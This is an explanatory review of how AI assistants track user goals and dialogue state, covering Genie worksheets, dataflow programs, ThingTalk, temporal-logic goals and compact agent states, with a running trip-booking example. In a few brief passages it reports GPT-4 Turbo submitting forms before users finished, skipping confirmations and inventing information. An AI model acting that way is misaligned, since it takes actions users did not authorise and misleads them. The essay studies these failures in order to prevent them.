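An assistant has to track what the user wants and decide what to ask and when to act. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Genie, a system that combines a slot-based record with ordinary code that makes these decisions. The Stanford team presented it at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2025.

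A developer describes each task in a worksheet, which lists the fields that the assistant needs and the actions that follow. Each field has a type and a description, and the developer can mark it as required or have the assistant confirm its value with the user. The developer can also tell the assistant to record a detail if the user mentions it but never to ask for it. A condition can restrict when a field or a whole worksheet applies so that, for example, the assistant asks only international students for a visa number. A second kind of worksheet describes a database that the assistant can search.

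During a conversation, the program fills in copies of these worksheets, which Genie's documentation calls task records and query records. A task record contains the name of the task, the values filled in so far, and whether the user or the assistant started the task. A query record contains the user's question, the formal database query, the databases it searches, and the results. A field in a task record can hold a database result, so Ana's trip could include a flight with its own price and arrival time instead of just a flight number. Genie keeps all the task records but only the query records that the latest turn refers to, which stops old search results from piling up.

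The language model has two main jobs. It first translates the user's message into changes to the record, using the current record and only the latest exchange from the conversation. For Ana's second message, the change could be a single line:

```
trip_1.arrival_date = "10 May"
```

Ordinary code then applies the change and decides what to do, in this order:

1. If the user asked a question, it runs the query and reports the answer, or asks for any detail that the query still needs.
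2. For each field that has just received a value, it asks for confirmation if the developer required it. Otherwise, it carries out any action attached to the field.
3. It carries out the actions of every task whose fields are complete.
4. It asks for the first required field that is still empty.

The language model then puts these decisions into words. It can't submit a booking early because it doesn't control when bookings are submitted. It can still write a wrong value in the record, so Genie includes its interpretation of a question in the answer and asks for confirmation before any action with lasting effects.

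### The Genie user study

Joshi and colleagues tested Genie with 62 people, who booked a restaurant, submitted a request to a university help desk or enrolled in two courses. They randomly assigned each person to Genie or to GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, in which the model itself determines when to call a function and with what values. Both systems used GPT-4 Turbo, looked the same to the user and had the same tool for searching the databases. The researchers judged from the conversations whether each user had achieved the goal.

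| Task | Goals completed with GPT-4 Turbo and function calling | Goals completed with Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant booking | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Help-desk request | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Course enrolment | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 21.8% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo submitted forms too early in all three tasks, skipped confirmations and invented information in about half of its conversations. The share of its moves that followed the developer's rules also fell by about 43 per cent over a conversation, compared with 8 per cent for Genie.

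Each task had only about ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, so one more success would have raised the model's score on that task by nearly ten points. The gap is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The model dates from April 2024, and newer models may follow a developer's rules much better without Genie.

Genie both adds a stored state and moves the decisions into code, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the record. A second experiment helps to separate the two effects. On StarV2, a set of scripted conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the dialogue state and a written description of the rules, and asked it to choose the assistant's next move. Its F1 scores, out of 100, were 55.1 on banking, 42.7 on trip directions and 82.5 on trivia. With Genie, they were 82.5, 83.4 and 92.7. Since the model already had a dialogue state without Genie,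 most of this gain probably comes from having code apply the rules. GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model, did almost as well with Genie as GPT-4 Turbo did.

In the user study, Genie translated 91.4 per cent of the content of users' messages correctly. Accuracy was lowest on the help-desk task, which had seven task worksheets, at 85.8 per cent. In 14 per cent of the errors on that task, the model changed an existing worksheet when it should have started a new one. If Ana asked about a second trip, in June, the same mistake would replace her Lisbon dates with the June ones.

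Genie costs about 25 per cent more to run than GPT-4 Turbo with function calling, because it calls the language model twice per turn. The developer's time may be a larger burden. Someone had to think of all 52 fields for the course assistant and all 18 conditions for the help desk in advance.

### Requests that don't fit the slots

Ana might say that she could arrive on the evening of 10 May or, if it saves €100, on the morning of the 11th. A slot for the arrival date takes one value, so the record would have to drop one of her options. One solution is to keep a separate frame for each option, as Microsoft's Frames dataset of trip-planning conversations does. Its conversations have an average of 6.71 frames, and one has 35. Two frames could hold Ana's two arrivals, but neither has a slot for the €100 saving that would make her choose the second.

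Simple comparisons are easier to handle because the designer can build them into the slot. "Latest arrival time" and "maximum total cost" each take an ordinary value, which the program treats as a limit. But the €900 covers both the flight and the hotel, so the program also needs a rule for adding them up. If Ana would pay €50 more to avoid a stopover, that preference relates two slots and doesn't fit in either. The record also doesn't specify which requirement she would relax first if no trip met them all.

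Conditions such as "I only need to be there by 18:00 if the dinner is on the 10th" raise a similar problem. Genie's worksheets support conditions, but the developer writes them before the conversation starts, so Ana can trigger existing ones but can't add her own. Formats that store the goal as a program or a logical formula are better suited to conditions that users add.

An assistant can handle references to earlier plans if it still has the old values. In one conversation from the Frames dataset, a search fails and the user tries Detroit instead. The annotation for the new trip links back to the first frame for the departure city and the date. If Ana asks for "the same hotel as last year", the assistant also needs records from previous conversations. It would find the hotel's name there but not her reason for liking it, which it would need to suggest another if the hotel were full.

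The datasets show little about how trackers handle requests that no designer foresaw. In SGD, the schema determines what the user asks for, so every request has a slot. MultiWOZ's users improvised their wording, but the researchers assigned their goals.

Suppose Ana wants a room where she can rehearse her talk aloud late at night. Her frame has no slot for noise, so a strict tracker would discard the request or force it into the slot for the hotel's location. A free-text field for special requests would preserve her words, but code can't check a hotel against them, so the language model would have to interpret them each time it considers a room.

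## Goals as programs and logical conditions

Ana's offer to arrive on the morning of 11 May if that saved €100 didn't fit into slots, because it compares two possible trips. It does fit into a short program:

```
options = flights to Lisbon arriving on the evening of 10 May
        + flights to Lisbon arriving on the morning of 11 May
choose the option with the lowest
          price + (€100 if it arrives on 11 May)
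```

If the fares are €420 for the 10th and €330 for the 11th, the program picks the 10th, because it counts the 11th as €430. If the fares change, the program can run again without more input from Ana. But a model has to write the program correctly, and Ana has to be able to tell whether it did.

### Revising a computation

*Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft assistant that turns every user message into a small program. Running the program adds to a dataflow graph, which is the dialogue state. The graph's nodes are values and function calls, and its links run from each input to the calls that use it.

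Later messages can reuse parts of it. An operation called `refer` finds something mentioned earlier, so "What day of the week is that?" becomes `dayOfWeek(refer())`. Another, `revise`, makes a modified copy of an earlier computation. If Ana's first message had become

```
planTrip(to     = "Lisbon",
         arrive = by(date = 11 May, time = 18:00),
         return = 13 May)
```

then her change of date would be

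```
revise(rootLoc = RoleConstraint(output),
       oldLoc  = RoleConstraint([arrive, date]),
       new     = 10 May)
```

In words, take her last request, find the date inside its arrival, and put 10 May there. (`planTrip` is invented for this example, but `revise` takes these three arguments in the real system.)

The result depends on what `oldLoc` points to. As written, it keeps the 18:00 limit. If it pointed to the whole of `arrive`, the limit would disappear along with the old date, so the model has to decide whether to keep the limit, which Ana didn't specify. If `oldLoc` asked only for "a date", two would match. The researchers' rule for such cases prefers the match that is fewest steps from the top of the computation. Here that is the return date, so Ana would be due home the day before she arrives.

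Revision deletes nothing, so she can still go back to her first plan. It also updates whatever depends on the changed part. If the hotel's check-in date is linked to the arrival date instead of copied from it, check-in also moves to 10 May. A frame needs a separate rule to do this.

The graph handles failures in the same way. "What do I have on February 30?" produces an exception, a special result that marks where the computation stopped, and the assistant asks whether the user meant another date. "I meant February 28" replaces the date, while "I meant March" replaces only the month. A missing detail or a declined credit card also produces an exception. Andreas and colleagues point out that the graph keeps the user's current goal even when the assistant can't carry it out. If Ana's flight sells out, the purchase fails but her request stays intact, and the repair comes from her next message.

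One version of `revise` changes a condition and weakens others that conflict with it. When the user extends a 3:00–3:30 meeting to 45 minutes, either the start or the end time has to change. That is harmless in a calendar, but if Ana asked for a better hotel, the same operation could drop her €900 limit unless the record marked it as fixed.

To test the design, the team collected SMCalFlow, a dataset of about 41,500 conversations about calendars, weather, places and people. A small neural network wrote the correct program for 66.5 per cent of test messages, but only 60.6 per cent when it had to write out the reused parts in full, without `refer` and `revise`. On messages that revised something, it scored 56.5 per cent with them and 47.4 per cent without. On MultiWOZ, where references are simpler, the two versions tied at 46.7 per cent joint goal accuracy. The network is far weaker than today's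 language models, so these figures are more useful for comparing the two ways of writing a change than for judging what an assistant could now achieve.

### Writing out the result instead

Lam, Campagna and colleagues (2022) object in *ThingTalk* that different edits can make the same change. Replacing Ana's date gives the same trip as replacing her whole arrival with "10 May by 18:00", so a model in training may see two different correct answers to the same message. Their language, ThingTalk, instead represents the request as it stands after the change.

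A ThingTalk statement has the form *q* ⇒ *a*, where *q* is a database query and *a* is an action that uses its result. "Play songs by Adele" becomes a search for songs by that artist, followed by a command to play the results. Queries can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and sort or count the results. A `monitor` construct runs a statement whenever the result of a query changes, so Ana's assistant could watch for a seat on the €420 flight. To keep the state short, ThingTalk stores only the last completed request and one unfinished request in each domain. It doesn't keep abandoned requests, so Ana would have to restate one to return to it.

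The language could express 98 per cent of the MultiWOZ test set, but the trained model wrote the exact statement for only 79 per cent of turns. Most of the failures were therefore the model's errors rather than limits of the language. The model got all the slots right in 87 per cent of turns, compared with 61 per cent for the best earlier system. But Lam and colleagues had relabelled the test set, so cleaner labels may explain part of that gain.

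### Feedback from running the code

*PyTOD* (Coca, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) returns to small edits and uses the program's own errors to correct them. It records Ana's change as a single assignment, much as Genie does.

The program runs each line as soon as the model writes it. If the line uses a field that doesn't exist, such as `to_city`, a second language model gets a multiple-choice question listing the real fields with their descriptions, and picks `destination_city`. If the assistant has just asked for a date and the new line doesn't supply one, the program uses a model to search the conversation for the date.

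The table compares PyTOD on SGD with two trackers of the same size that work out the state from scratch after each message. The stricter measure counts a turn as correct only if all earlier turns in the same task were also correct.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy | Stricter measure | Joint goal accuracy on services absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3ST | 76.5% | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| SDT-Seq | 82.7% | 74.2% | 78.9% |
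| PyTOD | 82.2% | 78.4% | 78.9% |

SDT-Seq scores slightly higher on the usual measure, but a developer must write an example conversation for each kind of request. PyTOD is more consistent, which spares users from having to repeat themselves. Without the two correction steps, PyTOD's joint goal accuracy falls to 74.6 per cent.

Execution feedback catches errors of form, but the line `x1.arrival_date = "11 May"` runs without an error even if the date is wrong. When Coca and colleagues examined 173 errors in seven services where PyTOD did poorly, 30 per cent involved copying a wrong value from an earlier step or failing to copy one, and another 25 per cent were other wrong values. In one car-rental service, PyTOD handled 90 per cent of searches correctly but only 26 per cent of the reservations that followed. Ana's trip has the same structure, since the dates in her flight search have to be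 carried over to the hotel booking.

### Goals as facts to be made true

A goal can specify what must be true at the end, whereas a program specifies what to compute. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, then works out how to reach the goal. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) gives the usual definition. A state of the world is a set of atoms, which are simple facts such as `booked(hotel)`, and any atom outside the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions and lists of the atoms it adds and deletes. The goal is also a set of atoms, and a plan reaches it if all of them are true after the last action.

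For Ana, buying a flight would require `available(flight)` and add `booked(flight)` to the state. When the flight sells out, the state no longer contains `available(flight)`, but the goal still includes `booked(flight)`.

But a goal of this kind covers only the final state. A plan that books six refundable hotels and then cancels five satisfies it as well as a plan that books one. Conditions on what happens along the way need another notation, and planning researchers often use linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is a sequence of states, and *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) builds formulas from atoms, "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next and until. Two others follow from these:

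- ○*φ* (next) means that there is a next step and *φ* holds at it.
- *φ* U *ψ* (until) means that *ψ* holds now or at some later step, and *φ* holds at every step before that.
- ◇*φ* (eventually) means that *φ* holds now or at some later step. It is short for *true* U *φ*.
- □*φ* (always) means that *φ* holds at every step from now on. It is short for ¬◇¬*φ*.

### One wish as a formula

Suppose Ana adds, "Don't pay for anything until I've approved the trip." The obvious translation is

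¬*pay* U *approve*.

Read back in full, this means that Ana approves the trip at some point, and that the assistant pays for nothing before then. She only said the second part. If she never approves, an assistant that waits patiently still violates the formula, and one that tries to satisfy it has a reason to press her. A better translation is

(¬*pay* U *approve*) ∨ □¬*pay*,

where ∨ means "or". Either she approves and the assistant pays for nothing before that, or it never pays at all. Logicians call this weak until. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent, to do nothing until she told it to, has the same form.

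A user could miss the difference in a quick read-back. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to turn each formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm it. Their rule for U produces "holds until", so Ana would see something close to her own sentence and accept it, even though the formula also commits her to approving.

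Once the formula is right, ordinary code can enforce it. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) uses the known result that every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts it only if it satisfies the formula. For Ana's rule, the machine needs three states: waiting, released and violated. It starts in waiting. Her approval moves it permanently to released, and a payment without approval moves it permanently to violated. The two translations differ only in whether the task may end in the waiting state. An assistant can check this machine before every payment without calling a language model.

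The machine can't determine whether *approve* is true. If Ana approves a trip with a €420 flight and the fare rises to €480, someone still has to decide whether her approval covers the higher fare. Tests of translation often skip this step of connecting symbols to the world, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) warns that these tests therefore overestimate accuracy.

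### Achieving, maintaining and preferring

The operators distinguish two kinds of goal that look the same in a list of slots. An achievement goal, written ◇*p*, is something to bring about, such as a confirmed flight. A maintenance goal, written □*p*, is a condition that must hold throughout, such as total spending of at most €900. An assistant can mark an achievement goal as done as soon as *p* is true, but it can't do the same for a maintenance goal until the task is over, because any later step might break the condition.

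The achievement goal ◇*booked* stays true even if the airline confirms the flight today and cancels it tomorrow. To require a booking that still exists at the end, the formula has to be ◇(*booked* ∧ ¬○*true*), because ¬○*true* holds only at the last step, which has no next step.

A preference is different again, because Ana will trade some of it for something else. In the previous section, she would pay €50 more to avoid a stopover. An LTLf formula is either true or false of a trip, so it can't express that trade, which needs a number. The table shows what happens when one of her wishes is under the wrong heading in the record.

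| Ana's wish | Correct heading | Recorded as | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most €900 | Maintain | Achieve | Checks the total after the €300 hotel, ticks it off, and buys a €650 flight |
| Spend at most €900 | Maintain | Prefer | Spends €950 to get a better arrival time |
| Have a confirmed flight | Achieve | Maintain | Reports failure at the start, because no flight is confirmed yet |
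| Avoid a stopover | Prefer | Maintain | Reports that no trip is possible when every remaining flight has a stopover |

The distinction matters most when Ana can't have everything. Suppose the €420 flight sells out, leaving one that costs €650 and arrives at 16:00 and another that costs €450 and arrives at 22:00. The hotel near the venue costs €300 and she can cancel it for free, while one across town costs €180. Ana wants to arrive by 18:00, spend under €900 in total and stay near the venue. She can meet any two of these goals, but arriving by 18:00 and staying near the venue would cost €950. Fouilhé and colleagues call such a set a minimal unsolvable subset, because dropping any one goal makes the rest possible. Their system computes these conflicts and the smallest sets of goals that a user could drop to resolve them. The calculation shows Ana's options but not which one she would choose.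 If the record lists all three goals as equally firm, the assistant has to ask her or guess.

Weighing goals is hard for people too. In the same study, 131 participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 possible goals with 224 conflicts between them. Each goal had a numerical value, and participants were offered a bonus for a high total. After up to 15 minutes with software that explained the conflicts, 19 of the participants had found the best combination. They were given the value of each goal, whereas Ana would have to assign the values herself.

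### What a model can write and a user can check

A richer language can express more goals, but models make more mistakes when writing in it. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested the translation of three sets of robot instructions into LTL, the version of the logic for infinite traces. They ran two large models once each and compared them with their own small translator, which classifies the instruction instead of generating text.

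| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands for a mine rover, built from 11 known families of patterns | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Errands such as visiting places and moving objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas, in shapes absent from the small translator's training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |

The three sets also differ in wording and subject, so the form of the goal may not explain the whole decline. Bayat and colleagues isolate the effect of form better. Using 897 randomly generated formulas and several English versions of each, they found that translation accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, even after they allowed for the length of the English sentence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 67.7 per cent right without examples, and 48.4 per cent right when the symbols stood for coloured areas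 on a robot's map. Most of the risk lies in the translation, because their software found a robot controller for 97.3 per cent of the correct translations it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

Random formulas are probably more complicated than anything Ana would ask for. The English sentences, which language models had reworded, were also often faulty. Human reviewers rewrote 29.3 per cent of them, which raised the average score by about nine points. Scoring can also be too strict. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that an earlier evaluation accepted only the expert's reading of an ambiguous sentence and rejected other plausible ones.

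A restricted language has the opposite weakness, because it can't express every wish. Schön and colleagues write accuracy as the probability that the language can express the user's wish, multiplied by the probability of a correct translation when it can. If a fixed list of patterns covered 80 per cent of wishes and a model translated 97 per cent of those correctly, the model would get about 78 per cent right overall. With a language that covered every wish, a model that translated 74 per cent correctly would do slightly worse.

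How a translator handles the other wishes matters more than those few points. The small translator always produces a valid formula, so it turns a wish outside its range into a different goal. In the design by Fouilhé and colleagues, the translator returns nothing if no formula fits, so the assistant can tell the user. They turned this feature off in their user study, so the study doesn't show how well it works.

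Users can check some forms more easily than others. Ana can read a table of slots at a glance. Fouilhé and colleagues consider LTLf unsuitable for people without training. Programs are hard to check even for trained people. When two more annotators reviewed the SMCalFlow test conversations, they changed something in a quarter of the turns. The SMCalFlow assistant avoided this problem by showing the finished calendar entry and asking "Does this look right?" An example works well for checking a single result, but it can't reveal whether a rule is missing. A trip that costs €750 looks the same whether or not the record contains the €900 limit. To check the limit, Ana would have to see whether the assistant rejects a €950 trip.

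### "A trip that will not tire me"

Some wishes are easy to write as formulas but hard to formalize correctly. If Ana asks for a trip that won't tire her, a model can produce □¬*tired*(*Ana*), which is short and well-formed. But it means that Ana is never tired, which no trip could satisfy. The assistant also can't observe whether *tired*(*Ana*) is true, and by the time Ana could report it, the trip would be under way.

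The assistant could instead use conditions it can check, such as no departure before 08:00, no stopover and at least nine hours in the hotel before the conference starts. As maintenance goals, these would rule out a direct flight at 07:50 but allow a 14:00 flight that lands at 17:30 and is followed by two hours of queues and trains. Some of the missing travel details would be easy to add, but how much each one tires Ana depends on her. If she sleeps well on planes and badly in hotels, the list prioritises time in the hotel when sleep on the plane would help her more.

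Her wish is also a matter of degree, so it is closer to a preference. The assistant could add €40 to a flight's price for a stopover and €60 for an early start, then choose the flight with the lowest total. But it would be guessing those amounts, and using a program to add them up precisely wouldn't make them more accurate.

A safer record would keep her sentence as she wrote it and store the substitutes beside it, labeled as the assistant's interpretations and treated as preferences. Code could still rank flights by them. If they ruled out every good option, the assistant could relax them without changing the €900 limit, and it could reread her sentence when choosing between an early direct flight and a later one with a stopover.

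## Acting from a structured state without the conversation

If an assistant keeps a record of Ana's trip but still gives the model the whole transcript, the model may use the outdated date of 11 May from her first message. A stricter design replaces the transcript with a structured state and the latest event, and the model chooses each action from those. An outdated date then disappears from the input when the state changes, and the input stays short however long the job runs. However, any detail missing from the state is permanently lost.

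### When a state is sufficient

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, define how much a state has to keep. They write the update as

*s*ₜ = *φ*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *o*ₜ is the latest observation, *a*ₜ₋₁ is the action before it, and *φ* is the update rule. The state starts out empty. The rule works only from the previous state and the latest event, because a rule that recomputed the state from the whole history would have to keep the history.

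A sufficient state is a summary of the past that lets an agent perform as well as it would with the whole past. To test for this, let *J*(full) be the share of tasks that a particular agent completes with the full transcript, and *J*(*φ*) the share it completes with the state alone. In their search for good update rules, Chittepu and colleagues accept *φ* if

*J*(*φ*) ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *J*(full),

with *ε* set to 0.10, so a state may cost up to a tenth of the agent's successes. The full transcript passes trivially, and the ideal is the smallest state that also passes.

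The agent doesn't have to behave the same way with the state as with the transcript. An assistant that books Ana's flight before her hotel does as well as one that books them in the opposite order. The paper proves that

*J*(full) − *J*(*φ*) ≤ |*J*(full) − *J*(*φ*)| ≤ *B*(*φ*),

where *B*(*φ*) adds up, over all the steps of a task, how much the two agents' probabilities of choosing each action differ. If *B* is small, the agent behaves almost as before and so succeeds almost as often. If only the left-hand side is small, it may act quite differently and may even succeed more often. More states pass this looser test, so the smallest one that passes can be smaller.

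However, the test averages over tasks, so it is weak at detecting missing constraints that rarely affect the outcome. Suppose a spending limit affects one trip in twenty. An assistant that completes every trip with the transcript would still complete 95 per cent of them with a state that never records the limit. That state would pass the test, even though it would fail Ana if her trip were one of those the limit affects.

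### Programs that maintain the state

Chittepu and colleagues write *φ* as a Python program and use a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to improve it by evolutionary search. The model modifies one program or combines two, and the agent attempts a set of training tasks using the state that the new program produces. If too many attempts fail, the model compares them with attempts that had the full transcript, identifies what the state was missing, and revises the program up to three times. The first program the model wrote was good enough for only two of the ten kinds of task.

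The tasks come from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments. For the simplest household task, finding an object and putting it somewhere, the final program records where the agent is, what it is holding and which places it has searched. Once the agent finds the object, the program deletes the list of places still to search.

The table gives average success over three runs for six of the ten kinds of task, along with the input per step.

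| Task | Success with the transcript | Success with the state | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object and put it somewhere | 99.3% | 95.7% | 281 → 82 |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | 69.6% | 73.2% | 519 → 245 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 92.0% | 88.5% | 430 → 402 |
| Classification experiment | 43.8% | 45.8% | 395 → 169 |
| Genetics experiment | 69.4% | 86.1% | 401 → 247 |
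| Forces experiment | 63.9% | 69.4% | 394 → 412 |

The largest cuts in input were 71 per cent in ALFWorld and 57 per cent in ScienceWorld. Over all 254 test tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the states than with the transcript, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −1.8 to +5.3, so the true effect could be a small loss or a moderate gain. When the agent had only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the state, it did 10 points worse than with the state. This suggests that what the agent keeps matters as well as how much, though in genetics the recent steps worked just as well.

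The search didn't find a compact state for two kinds of task, placing two objects and the forces experiment. The programs for these tasks keep the last 40 steps. Since the forces tasks end after 40 steps, both agents had the same information on them, and the difference in their scores is noise. The agent with the transcript scored 42, 92 and 58 per cent in its three runs on the 12 forces tasks.

These transcripts are short. In a longer test, where an agent had up to 576 steps to find an object in a maze of rooms, the transcript reached 27,500 tokens while the state stayed at about 250. Using the state instead of the transcript cut average input by 95 per cent. The difference in success wasn't statistically significant, but with 50 test episodes a moderate loss could go undetected.

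Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the state from the model to see which ones it needed. When they hid the record of which objects were already clean, success on the cleaning task fell from 73 per cent to 4 per cent, because the agent kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps. Similarly, an assistant with no record of having booked Ana's hotel could book it again and charge her twice.

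### The SKILL.state loop

A program can maintain a state only if it can parse what comes back from the environment, which is feasible for a simulated kitchen and much harder for emails and airline websites. Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026), in *SKILL.state*, have the language model update the state instead. Each step works as follows:

1. The program gives the model a fixed procedure *P*, the current state Σₜ and the latest observation *O*ₜ.
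2. The model reasons about what to do, then returns a patch ΔΣₜ, which lists the fields to change or delete, and an action.
3. The program checks the patch and merges it into the state, so that Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ ⊕ ΔΣₜ. If the patch is invalid, the program rejects it and has the model try again.
4. The program runs the action and discards the model's reasoning. The result becomes the next observation.

When Ana's assistant tries to buy the €420 flight, the model might return

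```
patch:   flight: booked, €420
         spent:  €720
action:  buy the €420 flight
```

The program merges the patch before it runs the action. If the flight has sold out, the state already contains a booking that doesn't exist, and the model has to undo both lines when it reads the airline's reply. It would be safer to mark the purchase as pending until the airline confirms it.

The main test is a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves. Messages arrive about deliveries, orders and shelf repairs, and the agent has to store, ship or move the right item. Badhe and colleagues compared four ways of running Gemini 3 Flash and scored each by the share of events it handled correctly.

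| What the model reads | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | Total tokens for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 2.6 million |
| Summary and the last three steps | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 6.2 million |
| Transcript and state | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 5.0 million |
| State and the latest observation | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.12 million |

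At 200 steps, the plain transcript scores 0.74, the transcript with an added state scores 0.88, and SKILL.state, which uses the state without the transcript, scores 0.94. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having the state, and a smaller part from removing the transcript. The tests with irrelevant messages support this. With 50 of them at each step, the transcript alone scores 0.53, while both versions with a state score 0.98. Removing the transcript clearly saves tokens, but it has only a modest effect on accuracy.

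The summary is a weak comparison because it was meant to shorten the transcript, but at 200 steps its prompts averaged 84,000 characters, compared with 48,000 for the transcript.

A fairer comparison gives every method the same amount of input. At 100 steps, with prompts of roughly 1,800 characters, SKILL.state scored 0.94, compared with 0.52 for a strictly limited summary, 0.22 for an automatic text compressor and 0.18 for the most recent steps. The warehouse favours SKILL.state, though, because the designer knows in advance that the agent will need exactly one kind of information, which item is on which shelf. A prompt with only the most recent steps leaves out where the agent put something 80 steps ago.

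Badhe and colleagues also ran SKILL.state on two public tests. InterCode CTF has 100 hacking puzzles in a Linux terminal, and SKILL.state used the same five fields for all of them, including the flags (hidden answers) found so far and the hypotheses already tested. It solved 54.2 per cent, compared with 43.2 for the transcript and 46.4 for the best alternative. In τ-Bench, a simulated customer asks for help with an order or a flight, and the scorer checks the final state of the company's database. SKILL.state passed 58.3 per cent of the retail tasks and 32.4 per cent of the airline tasks, compared with 48.2 and 21.8 for the transcript. In retail, its average prompt was 18 per cent longer than the transcript's, so a shorter input can't explain that gain. Badhe and colleagues give no margin of error for either test.

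### Where SKILL.state does worse

The advantage is less consistent in a simulated software project, where one action can change many facts at once. Merging a change, for example, updates the main branch and may affect other changes that are waiting. At 25 steps, SKILL.state scored 0.88, compared with 0.94 for the transcript with a state. This difference is small relative to the variation between runs, and by 100 steps SKILL.state was ahead, 0.78 to 0.63. But on jobs of a few dozen steps, dropping the transcript may not improve accuracy.

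Badhe and colleagues also changed the warehouse without the agent's knowledge, for example by moving an item, and then sent an alert. The systems that kept a history went on using the old fact for five to eight steps, while SKILL.state corrected it at once. But every system failed on a cancelled order, and on a closed request in the software project. Since the systems with a transcript failed too, these cases provide little evidence about whether to keep one. They matter here because a cancelled order is the closest these tests come to a user who no longer wants something.

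Weaker models have trouble maintaining the state at all. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.98 in the warehouse at 10 steps but only 0.42 at 100, the same as with both the transcript and a state. In 68 per cent of its errors, the model had overwritten or dropped existing entries while updating something else. Checking the form of a patch doesn't prevent this, because a patch that deletes Ana's €900 limit can be valid. Code could protect the limit by refusing any deletion that doesn't follow a message from her.

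The paper acknowledges three situations in which the state isn't sufficient:

- The designer doesn't know in advance which fields the task needs. Ana's wish for a room where she can rehearse aloud at night is an example.
- An early detail turns out to matter only later. The assistant may see the hotel's cancellation terms when it books, leave them out of the state, and need them when the flight sells out.
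- The task is about the history itself. If Ana asks why the assistant chose this hotel over a cheaper one, the state may contain the booking but not the comparison.

The cancellation terms are the hardest case because their usefulness isn't apparent when the model discards them. Adding fields reduces the risk, but makes the state longer and gives the model more to maintain.

### What the saving is worth

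If each step adds 500 tokens to a transcript and the model processes the whole transcript at every step, it processes about 2.5 million tokens over 100 steps. With a fixed prompt of 2,000 tokens, it processes 200,000, about a thirteenth as many. The total then grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

Prompt caching narrows the difference in cost, because only the latest 500 tokens of each transcript are new. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, the 100-step transcript would cost as much as 297,500 ordinary tokens:

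50,000 + 0.1 × 2,475,000 = 297,500.

The state changes at every step, so the provider can cache only the text that comes before it. If nothing in the prompt were cached, the state would still cost 200,000, and the transcript would now cost only about one and a half times as much. At these prices, the transcript would be cheaper for any job shorter than 61 steps. If half of the prompt were a fixed procedure that the provider could cache, the state would cost about 111,000 and would become cheaper than the transcript after about 26 steps.

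On very long jobs, using the state is much cheaper. Over 1,000 steps, the cached transcript would cost the same as 25 million ordinary tokens, and the uncached state the same as 2 million. Caching also doesn't improve accuracy, since the model still has to find the relevant facts in a long text. But for a trip like Ana's, which might take 20 or 30 steps, cost is a poor reason to discard the conversation. The token counts in these papers don't show this, because they weight cached and uncached tokens equally.

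Maintaining the state also costs money. In SKILL.state, the model writes a patch at every step, and providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Chittepu and colleagues' programs update the state without a model, but finding ten such programs took 5,948 trial runs and 17.7 million tokens for the models that wrote and criticised them. That search would make no sense for one unusual request, but a travel company could spread the cost over thousands of similar trips.

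### Summaries in the model's own words

Both of these approaches fit the state to a type of task in advance, through fields chosen by a designer or a program found by search. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a general prompt to have the model include all important new information in a belief state, a written account of what it knows so far. At each step, the model first rewrites the belief state using its last action and the response to it. In a second call, it chooses its next action from the belief state alone.

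In theory, dropping the conversation need not make an assistant's actions worse. A classical result in control theory is that an exact probability distribution over the possible situations is enough to act optimally, without the history. A language model's written account only approximates that distribution.

Lidayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on five tasks: the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Twenty Questions, guessing a city, and diagnosing a customer's faulty device or car. The models generally did worse with the belief state alone than with the full history. The largest drops were 17 per cent for Gemini, 58 per cent for R1 and 50 per cent for V3. Where the gap was large, models usually did better with both than with the belief state alone.

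The models went wrong because their belief states sometimes contained errors, such as a false conclusion that the secret code couldn't repeat a digit, or a guess the model had never made. These errors carried over to later steps. A model with the full history could go back to the original clues, but a model without it could recover only when new evidence contradicted the mistake, and by then it might have run out of guesses.

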